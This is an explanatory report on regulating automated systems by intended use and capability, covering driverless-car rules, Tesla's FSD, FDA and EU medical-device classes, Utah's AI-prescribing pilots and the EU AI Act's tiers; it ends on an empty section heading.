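In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, together with a parallel technical regulation for countries that don't use the UN's approval system. The first regulation's two main requirements, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), are a safety case and a management system for finding and correcting hazards throughout the vehicle's life. Manufacturers must support the safety case with simulations, track tests and road tests,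 and keep reporting after the vehicles go on sale. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft technical regulation avoided setting a single performance threshold.

The UN regulation can't take effect before the end of 2026, because governments have six months to object. It also covers less than California's permits do, since it provides a common way to approve a type of vehicle but leaves national and local authorities to decide which services may run on which streets. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but cautioned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that they don't definitively validate the technology.

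### The driver-assistance gap

California's permits apply only to systems at Levels 3 to 5. If a maker designs its system to be supervised by a driver, the system is Level 2 and needs no test miles, safety case or permit, however capable it is. Medical-device law also relies heavily on the maker's declaration, but that declaration concerns the product's purpose.

The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which can follow a route through city traffic, steering, changing lanes and responding to traffic lights. In letters to the DMV in late 2020, Tesla's lawyers argued that the city-street version was Level 2 because it needed constant supervision and couldn't reliably handle situations such as roadworks and emergency vehicles. That is a fair reading of the SAE standard, which classifies a system by the role its maker designs for it.

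The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, can still investigate defects at any level. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into 2.88 million Teslas after reports of cars running red lights and moving into oncoming lanes. The Chinese news agency Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) cites 58 reports, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people.

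A second inquiry concerns poor visibility. NHTSA lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and in March 2026 raised the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually comes before a recall. The case covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. Electrek also reports that the agency found that the system failed to warn drivers when glare or fog blinded its cameras, and that Tesla may have under-reported related crashes. A driver-assistance system needs that warning because drivers have less reason to intervene if they don't know that the cameras can't see.

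*Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal collision on a New Jersey highway. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified others in federal filings. "Engaged" means only that the system was active at some point in the 30 seconds before impact, so these reports don't establish that the system caused the crashes. Outsiders often can't investigate further, because NHTSA lets manufacturers keep confidential the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was within its operational design domain.

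Tesla says that drivers remain responsible and that FSD makes driving safer. Its website states that the features now in use require active supervision. The company didn't immediately respond to questions about the visibility inquiry, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday. In a letter to NHTSA, Senator Markey's office (2026) notes that Tesla has repeatedly described FSD as far safer than human driving but, citing a Reuters investigation, calls the supporting analysis weak and misleading.

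Even a sound analysis of those figures couldn't show how well the software drives alone. If a driver takes the wheel in time to prevent a collision, the mile counts as a safe one for FSD. The crash rate measures the driver and the software together, so it could stay low even if the software made frequent mistakes, as long as drivers caught them. California requires permit holders to report each time a test driver takes over because of a system failure. It doesn't require this of companies selling driver assistance, although their cars cover far more miles and their drivers have had no special training.

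Tesla now has cars on both sides of the legal line between driver assistance and automated driving. In September 2026 it began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) records that the agency opened an audit of Tesla's certification the same day. The following month NHTSA opened a file on a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) refers to the software in these robotaxis, some of which are ordinary Model Ys, as an automated driving system. FSD in a customer's Model Y, by contrast, counts as driver assistance.

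State regulators also have more control once a car has no human driver. When Tesla asked Nevada to allow up to 5,000 robotaxis in Las Vegas, the state at first allowed 10, capped their speed at 45 mph and barred airport pickups (Popa, 2026, *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10*). In the San Francisco area, Tesla keeps a person at the wheel and runs its ride service under a charter permit, the kind limousine firms hold. This was still the case in December 2026, according to an AI-generated Chinese article (洗车日, 2026, *特斯拉没进加州自动驾驶许可名单，还能跑机场吗？*).

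California has tried to narrow the gap with a 2026 definition that covers a vehicle "capable or designed with the goal" of operating at Level 3 or above. The DMV may judge this from demonstrations, other regulators' reports and news coverage, so officials don't have to accept the maker's label. But the definition still refers to the SAE standard, so a maker could argue that a feature designed for constant supervision is automatically Level 2.

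Rules should add duties for makers according to what their systems do on the road. If a system can steer, control speed and respond to traffic on ordinary streets for minutes at a time, its maker should have to report miles, crashes and driver takeovers, and show that drivers keep watching. Requiring a driverless permit for every capable system would go too far, since an attentive driver prevents crashes. The UN already has a separate regulation for approving driver-assistance systems, and Britain's Act will make it an offence to market an unauthorised car in a way that suggests it can drive itself. Drafters of rules for software agents face the same problem if they exempt any product whose instructions tell the user to check its work.

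## Classing by intended use: medical devices

A carmaker can avoid California's permits by designing its software for a driver who supervises it. Medical-device makers have a similar choice, because a product's legal class depends mainly on its intended purpose, meaning the use its maker declares. The same program may be an unregulated wellness app or a device that needs official clearance, depending on what the maker claims it can treat or diagnose.

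### Three classes and three routes to market

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has sorted about 1,700 types of device into three classes, according to its *Classify Your Medical Device*. The FDA's *Regulatory Controls* lists the risk level of each class.

| Class | Risk | Example | Usual route to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Low to moderate | Elastic bandage | No review before sale for most types |
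| II | Moderate to high | Infusion pump | 510(k) clearance |
| III | High | Pacemaker | Premarket approval |

To get 510(k) clearance, a maker must show that its device is substantially equivalent to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. The two must have the same intended use, and any new technology must not raise different questions of safety. Many makers show equivalence without a trial on patients.

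A new type of device has no predicate and would automatically fall into Class III. If its risk is low or moderate, the maker can instead make a De Novo request, asking the FDA to create a new Class I or II category. Later devices can use the new device as their predicate. Premarket approval, the strictest route, requires the maker to give the FDA valid scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, according to the FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*.

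### How serious the illness, how much the advice counts

In 2014 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published a finer scale for software that has a medical purpose but is not part of a physical device. The scale rates software by how serious the patient's condition is and how much weight the software's output carries. The software may itself diagnose or treat, drive the next step (for example, by deciding which patient a doctor sees first), or only inform a doctor who has other sources.

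The EU has a similar rule, Rule 11 of its 2017 Medical Device Regulation. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa. It rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration or an operation, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. EU guidance matches these classes to the international categories, which run from I to IV:

| Condition | Diagnoses or treats | Drives the next step | Informs |
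|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | IV (EU class III) | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) |
| Serious | III (EU class IIb) | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |
| Not serious | II (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) | I (EU class IIa) |

The EU requires an independent body to check products in class IIa and above before sale, and this includes even software that only informs a decision about a minor condition. The FDA helped write the international scale but doesn't use it to assign legal classes.

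### Classing three products

**A wellness chatbot.** Suppose a company sells a chatbot that suggests breathing exercises and regular bedtimes to people who want to feel calmer. It claims no medical purpose, so the chatbot isn't a medical device in the United States or the EU, and the international scale doesn't apply. If the company advertises the same chatbot as a treatment for depression, it becomes a device in both. The FDA puts computerised behavioural therapy for psychiatric conditions in Class II, though a chatbot that talks freely may differ too much from the scripted programs already on sale to use one as a predicate. Depression is at least a serious condition and the software treats it, which gives category III and EU class IIb. (Some American states ban AI therapy altogether.)

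Stroke-flagging software reads brain scans and alerts a specialist when it suspects a blocked artery, while a radiologist still reads every scan as usual. In 2018 the FDA authorized the first such tool, Viz.ai's ContaCT, through De Novo as a Class II device, and later tools could use it as a predicate. The software falls into category III because a stroke is critical and the alert drives the next step. The EU guidance points to class IIb, although a strict reading of Rule 11 could give class III because a missed stroke can kill.

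TSolution One, a surgical robot made by Think Surgical, plans a knee or hip operation from the patient's anatomy and then mills the bone by itself while the surgeon watches. The FDA cleared it in 2015 as a Class II device. The international scale doesn't cover software that drives a machine. In the EU, such software takes the machine's class, which for a powered bone cutter would probably be IIb. But the EU places a treatment device in class III if its own built-in diagnosis largely determines the treatment, as in an automated defibrillator. A robot that chose its cuts based on what its sensors detected inside the patient might therefore move up to class III, a rare case in which autonomy affects the classification.

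How well any of these products performs doesn't affect its class. A stroke tool that misses 5% of blocked arteries is in the same class as one that misses 20%. The class determines how much evidence the maker must provide, and reviewers then use that evidence to judge whether the device is good enough. Together, classification and review form a minimum-competence rule whose strictness depends on how much harm an error could do.

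No level of capability by itself makes a product a medical device. A wellness chatbot would not be a device even if it ran on a general-purpose model that can diagnose rare diseases. The FDA considers what the maker intends, and it can look beyond the label to advertising and other evidence of that intent.

### Surgical robots with different autonomy and the same class

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, screened 37,981 records and found 49 robots that the FDA had cleared, or cleared again with new functions, between 2015 and 2023. They rated each robot's autonomy on a five-level scale.

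| Level | What the robot does | Robots | With clinical test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves only under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 | 13 |
| 2 | Carries out set actions within a task | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | Plans for the individual patient, then acts under supervision | 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Operates with little or no human involvement | 0 | – |

All 49 robots were Class II, and 44 had been cleared through the 510(k) route. The three at autonomy level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Makers of the more autonomous robots submitted clinical data more often, so autonomy may affect what evidence is submitted even though it doesn't change the class. Only seven robots were above level 1, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

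The FDA has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that a surgeon directly controls the instruments. That description fits a robot that copies the surgeon's hand movements much better than one that mills bone by itself. Lee, Baker and colleagues also warn of "predicate creep", in which small differences between each new robot and its predicate add up until the last robot differs greatly from the first. Three of the makers advertised AI functions that don't appear in the FDA's public summaries of their robots.

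They don't want autonomy to replace the present classes, because the risk depends on the procedure. A robot that harvests hair follicles by itself can do less harm than a surgeon-controlled one operating near the heart. Similarly, the FDA approved cornea-reshaping lasers as Class III devices, while the bone-milling robot is Class II, though both carry out a programmed sequence under supervision. *Surgery 4.0*, an article from August 2026, puts both at level 4 of a six-level scale. A law that uses a surgical autonomy level would have to define it, because the same bone-milling robot can be level 3 or level 4 depending on the definition.

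### What recalls reveal about the evidence

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against the agency's recall database. Makers had recalled 60 of them, or 6.3%, in 182 recall events. About 43% of these events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate that earlier research found for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6–4.7).

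A larger statistical model gives weaker support for that link. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices; makers had recalled 43 of them. Before adjustment, makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other features, devices with missing study information had an estimated 1.39 times the hazard of recall, but the 95% interval ran from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

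Hardware mattered more. Makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device and 2.1% of software-only products. The adjusted hazard of recall was about four and a half times as high for products with hardware, with an interval from 1.9 to 10.7. Lee, Kramer and colleagues didn't adjust for hardware, which could explain part of their result. The two studies also draw on the same FDA list, so neither independently confirms the other.

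Recalls are an imperfect measure of harm. A company that monitors its product closely may recall it sooner, and a maker may correct software in an update that nobody labels a recall. The FDA classed the devices in the study by Ren and colleagues according to their declared purpose, but people didn't always use them as their makers expected. Regulators' databases recorded such usage problems for 31 devices, and makers recalled 12 of these.

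Lee, Kramer and colleagues suggest requiring prospective tests, in which researchers follow new patients, or granting clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. Lapsing clearances would especially suit AI products, because evidence from real use becomes available soon after they go on sale.

### What the FDA stopped reviewing in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised two guidance documents without inviting public comment. One concerns decision-support software for health professionals. Under a 2016 law, such software isn't a medical device if it meets four conditions:

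- it doesn't analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or continuous readings from a sensor;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports or recommends decisions to a health professional, not a patient;
- it explains the basis of its advice well enough that the professional needn't rely mainly on it.

The stroke tool fails the first condition because it analyses scans, so it still needs review under the new guidance. The guidance mainly changes how the FDA treats software that offers a single recommendation. In 2022 the FDA said such software was a device. It now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

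The FDA also loosened its oversight of some risk scores, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) explain in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. A program no longer needs FDA review to estimate a patient's future risk of a heart attack or stroke from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. It still needs review if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because a doctor in a hurry has little chance to check its reasoning. The guidance sets no exact cutoff between a day and several years.

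The other document covers wellness products. A wristband may now estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen without review if it doesn't pierce the skin and its maker sells it only for wellness. The maker can't claim that it diagnoses disease or replaces an authorised device, and the product can't guide treatment. A wellness product can still have the same sensor and accuracy as an authorised medical device. In 2025 the FDA had taken the opposite view when it warned the company Whoop that measuring blood pressure was inherently medical.

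The best argument for the changes is that the old policy could make software worse. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that developers found it hard to avoid device status and still follow good clinical practice when only one treatment was right. Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA had been too cautious about low-risk software. They add that the agency sometimes treated small companies that asked it for advice more strictly than large technology firms selling similar products. *FDA's Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, from the law firm Honigman, disputes that the changes are wholesale deregulation.

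But Gonzalez and Newberger question whether the FDA put innovation ahead of patient safety, since a risk score that nobody has properly validated can mislead a doctor. Covington notes that the guidance leaves "clinically appropriate" undefined, so developers must judge when one recommendation is enough. The wellness rules, oddly, allow a wristband to tell its owner that seeing a doctor might help, but not that the reading was abnormal. The FDA withdrew its guidance on international principles for the clinical evaluation of medical software the same day, according to Akin's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026).

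The fourth condition is the most useful part of this law for drafters. It makes exemption from review depend on whether a person can check the output in the time available. ExxonMobil's reviewers used a similar test to decide how far an agent could act alone. The condition is also the hardest to enforce, because a doctor can be shown a full explanation and never read it.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

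Retraining a device's software may change how well it works, and a significant change ordinarily requires a new submission to the FDA. Since 2022, American law has let the FDA approve some changes in advance, through a "predetermined change control plan". In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test and release each one, and the risks they may create. If a later update stays within the plan and passes the tests, the maker can release it without a new submission.

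Suppose the maker of a stroke tool wants to extend it to scans from a new brand of scanner. The maker's plan might require retraining on those scans, a test on images the developers have never used, and a minimum detection rate for both the old and the new scanners. It might also require the maker to restore the previous version if performance falls in use. Letting the tool make the final diagnosis would change its intended purpose, so the maker would still need to file a new submission for that.

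The plan depends on the quality of its test. A test on 300 blocked arteries could easily miss a drop of two percentage points in the detection rate, so the reviewers should settle the number of scans as well as the pass mark.

California's permits for driverless testing would benefit from something similar, since they don't list new driving software among the changes that require another application. The method suits a product whose maker controls the whole program, but a company that builds a medical chatbot on another firm's model usually can't promise how that model will change.

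### Utah's staged permission to prescribe

Utah is testing whether it can give an AI system wider permission as evidence accumulates. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which its software diagnoses mild acne from a questionnaire and a face scan, and prescribes treatment. Doctors supervise the software less closely over three stages, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

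| Stage | Patients | What physicians review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human | None given |

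The state's own *Frequently Asked Questions* matches the table, but ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes daily reviews in stage 2 and weekly samples in stage 3.

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If a serious failure occurs, the company must report it within 24 hours, and physicians go back to approving every prescription. The software can choose only from approved creams and other topical treatments, and must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, pregnant or severely affected. These limits matter more than the agreement rate because they keep the worst likely mistake small.

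Meeting the thresholds proves fairly little. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could be from about 89% to 98%. If 500 patients have no serious event, the true rate of serious events could still be one in 170. In stage 3, a fault that affected ten patients would have a 65% chance of appearing in the 10% sample (1 − 0.9¹⁰). This evidence may be enough for acne cream, especially as physicians also review every reported side effect, but it would be far too little for heart drugs.

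An earlier Utah pilot lets Doctronic's software renew existing prescriptions for a list of common medicines. At first, the software could move beyond full physician review after 250 renewals in total, so a good record with one kind of drug could have ended full review for all of them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since corrected this by requiring 250 renewals in each group of medicines. California likewise requires more test miles before a driverless car may use a new type of road.

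Utah's medical board objected that Doctronic's system would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician still approved every renewal. After about three months, the state had heard of no serious safety incidents, but its status report on the pilot acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found that the software might be vulnerable to deliberate attempts to mislead it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that, in early data, physicians agreed with the system about as often as with each other. Agreement between physicians is a more informative standard than a fixed 95%, because competent doctors often disagree.

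Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks Utah has in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. Utah replies to such concerns that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name and that patients keep their right to sue. The companies also can't use their terms of service to disclaim liability for medical harm, as the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) specifies for Nolla.

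The pilot's position in federal law is less clear. Utah can relax its own licensing rules, but not FDA requirements. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asks whether Nolla's software is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed FDA review before the pilot began. The software analyses images and gives its results directly to patients, so it doesn't appear to qualify for the decision-support exemption.

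### What simulated cases can license

Seventeen days after Nolla's pilot began, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system with much broader diagnostic ability but no comparable permission to treat patients. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. MAI-DxO coordinates several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests, debate the results and settle on a diagnosis, while tracking the cost.

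Microsoft tested its diagnostic tool, MAI-DxO, on 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that the tool diagnosed 83% of them correctly, compared with 22% for generalist physicians without reference materials and 36% for those who could use textbooks and the internet. On cases drawn from American emergency admissions, the tool scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

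These large differences show that the system can reason through hard cases better than a generalist working alone. But hospitals usually send such cases to specialists or a team, and neither took part in the comparison. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) attributes much of the gain to the underlying models rather than to Microsoft's panel. An approval for MAI-DxO would therefore have to name the underlying model.

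Simulated cases can also misrepresent how often a system's alarms are false. Suppose a system catches 90% of patients with a dangerous disease and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If half the patients in the test cases have the disease, 90% of its alarms are correct. In an emergency department where one patient in 100 has it, 1,000 patients would produce nine correct alarms and 99 false ones, so only about 8% would be correct. Published teaching cases are particularly unsuitable for measuring false alarms, because nearly all of them describe someone with an unusual illness.

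A simulated patient also can't be harmed by an unnecessary biopsy or fail to take a prescribed drug. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study didn't establish any effect on patients' health. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Results like Microsoft's are good enough to justify a first stage like Utah's, in which physicians approve every decision before it reaches a patient, but they can't justify removing that approval. Similarly, controlled tests in California qualify a car only for road testing with a trained driver.

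Simulation remains necessary after a supervised pilot, because a pilot includes too few rare cases. If a disease affects one patient in 100,000, a pilot with 500 patients has about a 0.5% chance of including anyone who has it. A regulator could require a diagnostic system to pass tests on simulated cases of rare, dangerous diseases at every update, and use supervised practice to measure its errors on common diseases.

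American law might not require either test. If Microsoft sold MAI-DxO as a system that diagnoses critical illness by itself, it would fall into category IV on the international scale and class III in the EU. If the company instead sold it to doctors for non-urgent cases, had it list several possible diagnoses with its reasons, and kept it from analysing scans, it might need no FDA review.

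## Sorting uses and models into tiers: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, extends the approach of medical-device law to AI in general. The rules for a system depend largely on what its provider, usually the developer, says it is for. The Act sorts these uses into tiers mostly without regard to how capable the system is. It separately sorts general-purpose AI models by capability, but a model's tier doesn't restrict where anyone may use it.

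### The scale for uses

| Tier | Examples | Main consequence | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Some kinds of social scoring; reading employees' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use AI for this | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk: listed uses (Annex III) | Ranking job applicants, scoring a person's credit | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight | 2 December 2027 |
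| High-risk: regulated products (Annex I) | AI that controls a lift's doors | As for listed uses | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must know that they are dealing with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| Minimal risk | Film recommendations | No specific duties | – |

An estimate from the time when the European Commission was preparing its proposal put 85% of AI systems in the lowest tier.

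According to the European Commission's *Article 6* page, an AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, provided the product needs a third-party assessment before sale. A system can also be high-risk if its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas such as education, employment and law enforcement. Most Annex III entries concern decisions about people. The entry on critical infrastructure is closer to a surface rule, because it covers safety components used to manage road traffic or to supply water, gas, heating or electricity.

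A provider can exempt an Annex III system that poses no significant risk if the system does one of four things:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of something a person has already done;
- it detects patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result;
- it prepares material for someone else's assessment.

A program that sorts job applications by language could be exempt from high-risk status. One that predicts which applicants will work hardest couldn't, because it profiles people, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

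Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself move a system to a lower tier. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't use it as a factor in classifying them. Under American medical device law, by contrast, a doctor's ability to check the advice from decision-support software can help exempt it.

### The scale for models

The Act gives extra duties to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model counts as one if it has high-impact capabilities, which the European Commission's *Recital 111* page defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* text, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. Compute is becoming a weaker guide to ability, however. According to Hannes Snellman's *Chapter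 V*, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the high-impact condition, or of learning that it will.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It may consider how many businesses and people use the model, so a less capable model could qualify because of its reach. A developer can later ask the Commission to reconsider.

The compliance guide *EU AI Act* lists four extra duties for developers of systemic-risk models: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents, and ensuring cybersecurity. None of these duties bars a model from being used in a hospital, controlling a robot or accessing a bank account. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. But that power concerns the model's supply in the EU, and the Act has no standing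 list of settings where a systemic-risk model may not be used.

### Where the two scales meet

A system can be in a high tier for its use and a low tier for its model, or the reverse. A small program that ranks job applicants is high-risk, though its model may have been trained with far fewer than 10²⁵ operations. A holiday planner built on a frontier model may only have to disclose that it is an AI, while the model's developer has all the systemic-risk duties.

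Capability can matter even when systems are classified by use. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly where the system's capabilities make such uses feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if the advertising showed a manager using the product to choose whom to hire. The guidelines aren't binding, and the consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026.

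From 2 December 2026, the amended Act goes further by banning AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, a provider can break the ban without intending this use if the system's design or capabilities make such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The ban works like a maximum-capability rule, but only for one narrow ability.

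Conversely, the scale for models gives some weight to how a model can act. Annex XIII, the counterpart of Annex III for models, sets out the criteria for designating a model as a systemic risk. Prighter's *Annex XIII* lists criteria such as the number of parameters, the training data and the kinds of input and output. The criteria also include a model's autonomy and the tools it can use, which the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says can be decisive.

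The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, is more specific. Its chapter on safety and security lists "model affordances" among the sources of systemic risk that developers should consider. These include access to tools, computing power and physical systems such as critical infrastructure. The list also covers the level of human oversight and interactions with other AI systems. The Code also calls for testing a model with tools and supporting software like those it will have in use. The European Commission cites these passages when explaining how the Act applies to agents.

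The Code addresses the model's developer, who may respond by withholding a tool or restricting access. It doesn't set rules for which models a hospital or warehouse may connect to its own machines. A drafter could join the two scales by requiring extra safeguards wherever a systemic-risk model can operate equipment such as the valves of a water supply.

### Classifying a warehouse humanoid

Suppose a company builds a two-legged robot to carry boxes in a warehouse where people also work. The robot runs on another developer's frontier model. A separate camera program, which also uses machine learning, stops the robot when someone comes too close.

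The systemic-risk duties apply to the model's developer and don't require the robot maker to get approval before putting the model in a robot. The maker then checks the robot against the list of prohibited uses. For instance, the robot may not watch workers' faces to judge whether they are bored.

For AI in machines and robots, Ahmadi and Haas (2026) identify two main categories to check, the first of which is safety components. The camera program is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent injury, and the European Commission gives almost the same example in its draft guidelines. The frontier model is less obviously one, since its purpose is to move boxes. The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, but it includes any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety, and this covers a model that could make the robot walk into a worker.

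The robot may still not meet the other condition, which is that the Machinery Regulation, the EU's safety law for machines, requires a third-party assessment. The regulation's list of machines and components that need stricter assessment doesn't include robots as such, but it does include safety components that use machine learning and have "self-evolving behaviour". This could cover the camera program, though it's unclear whether a network that stops learning before sale counts as self-evolving.

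If the maker replaced the camera program with an ordinary laser scanner, the robot might not be on the list. It would then not be high-risk by the product route, even though a frontier model controlled its arms. An outside check of the robot's radio wouldn't make it high-risk either, because the 2026 amendments disregard assessments that concern only interference. But if the robot is on the list, the maker can't avoid high-risk status by doing its own assessment against official standards, even where machinery law allows self-assessment.

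Until July 2026, the Act's requirements were set to apply directly to high-risk robots. The European Parliament and Council then moved machinery to the part of Annex I to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. The Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. In the meantime, EU countries may let makers test such robots in real conditions under a national framework.

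This change spares makers from complying with two overlapping laws, as the law firm Cooley explains. It also makes the protection depend on rules the Commission has not yet adopted. The amendments require a level of protection consistent with the Act's, and ordinary machine-safety law still applies.

Other uses could bring the same robot back under the Act directly. For example, if its software also rated workers' speed for their managers, that would be an Annex III use, and the Act's requirements would apply from 2 December 2027. That is eight months before AI-specific rules would apply to the software that could injure workers.

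If the maker instead sold the robot to give physiotherapy, it would probably be a medical device that needs a third-party assessment. Linklaters' *Omnibus Agreement* (2026) reports that negotiators considered exempting medical devices and toys along with machinery, but the compromise did not exempt medical devices or toys. The Act's requirements would therefore apply directly to the robot from August 2028.

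None of these results depends on how well the model controls the robot. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust but sets no minimum level for either, so how capable a system must be in practice will depend on technical standards and on the assessors.

### Classifying an agent with access to a company's accounts

The Act has no separate category for agents. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the Act covers them mainly as general-purpose AI systems, along with its transparency rules for generative AI (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI agents covered by EU rules ‘mainly’ as general-purpose AI systems*). The 2026 amendments include "Agentic AI" in a list of codes for the technologies an assessment body is qualified to check, but this doesn't put agents in any tier.

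An agent that can read a firm's ledgers and pay its bills isn't part of a machine or any other product in Annex I, so the product route doesn't apply. Even inside such a product, an agent that could cause only financial loss wouldn't be a safety component, because the European Commission doesn't count purely financial loss as endangerment. The agent's tier therefore depends on which tasks the firm gives it.

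| Task | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay suppliers' invoices | Minimal risk | Not a listed use |
| Email a supplier's clerk about a late delivery | Transparency | The clerk must know that the sender is an AI, unless this is obvious |
| Score individual customers' credit | High-risk | Annex III lists it |
| Use staff records to recommend dismissals | High-risk | Annex III lists it |

The duty to disclose doesn't apply if the supplier also uses an agent and the two agents deal only with each other, according to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*.

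Permissions matter little on this scale. An invoice agent that can empty the firm's bank account without asking anyone is in the same tier as one that only suggests payments for a clerk to approve. ExxonMobil's reviewers would have treated them very differently, because money sent to a fraudster is hard to recover. Other laws, such as those on payments and data protection, may still apply.

A provider can't lower the tier by dividing the work among several agents. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft guidelines require providers to classify cooperating agents as one system. Only a separable part that does purely procedural or preparatory work, and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose, can stay outside that classification.

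A change of use can also shift responsibility. If a vendor sells the agent for bookkeeping and the firm starts using it to decide whom to dismiss, the firm has changed the intended purpose and takes on the provider's duties. Under the 2026 amendments, the vendor must help with documents and technical access, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn the agent into a high-risk system.

If the model's developer also sells the agent, the Commission's AI Office generally has sole authority over that company's compliance. If another firm builds the agent on a model it has bought, national authorities usually supervise compliance.

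*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes that providers first list the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects, then work out which laws each action triggers. This list comes close to describing the agent's deployment surface. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. A firm that let its bookkeeping agent learn from experience would therefore risk failing those requirements once it added credit scoring, a high-risk use.

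### How consistently companies classify their systems

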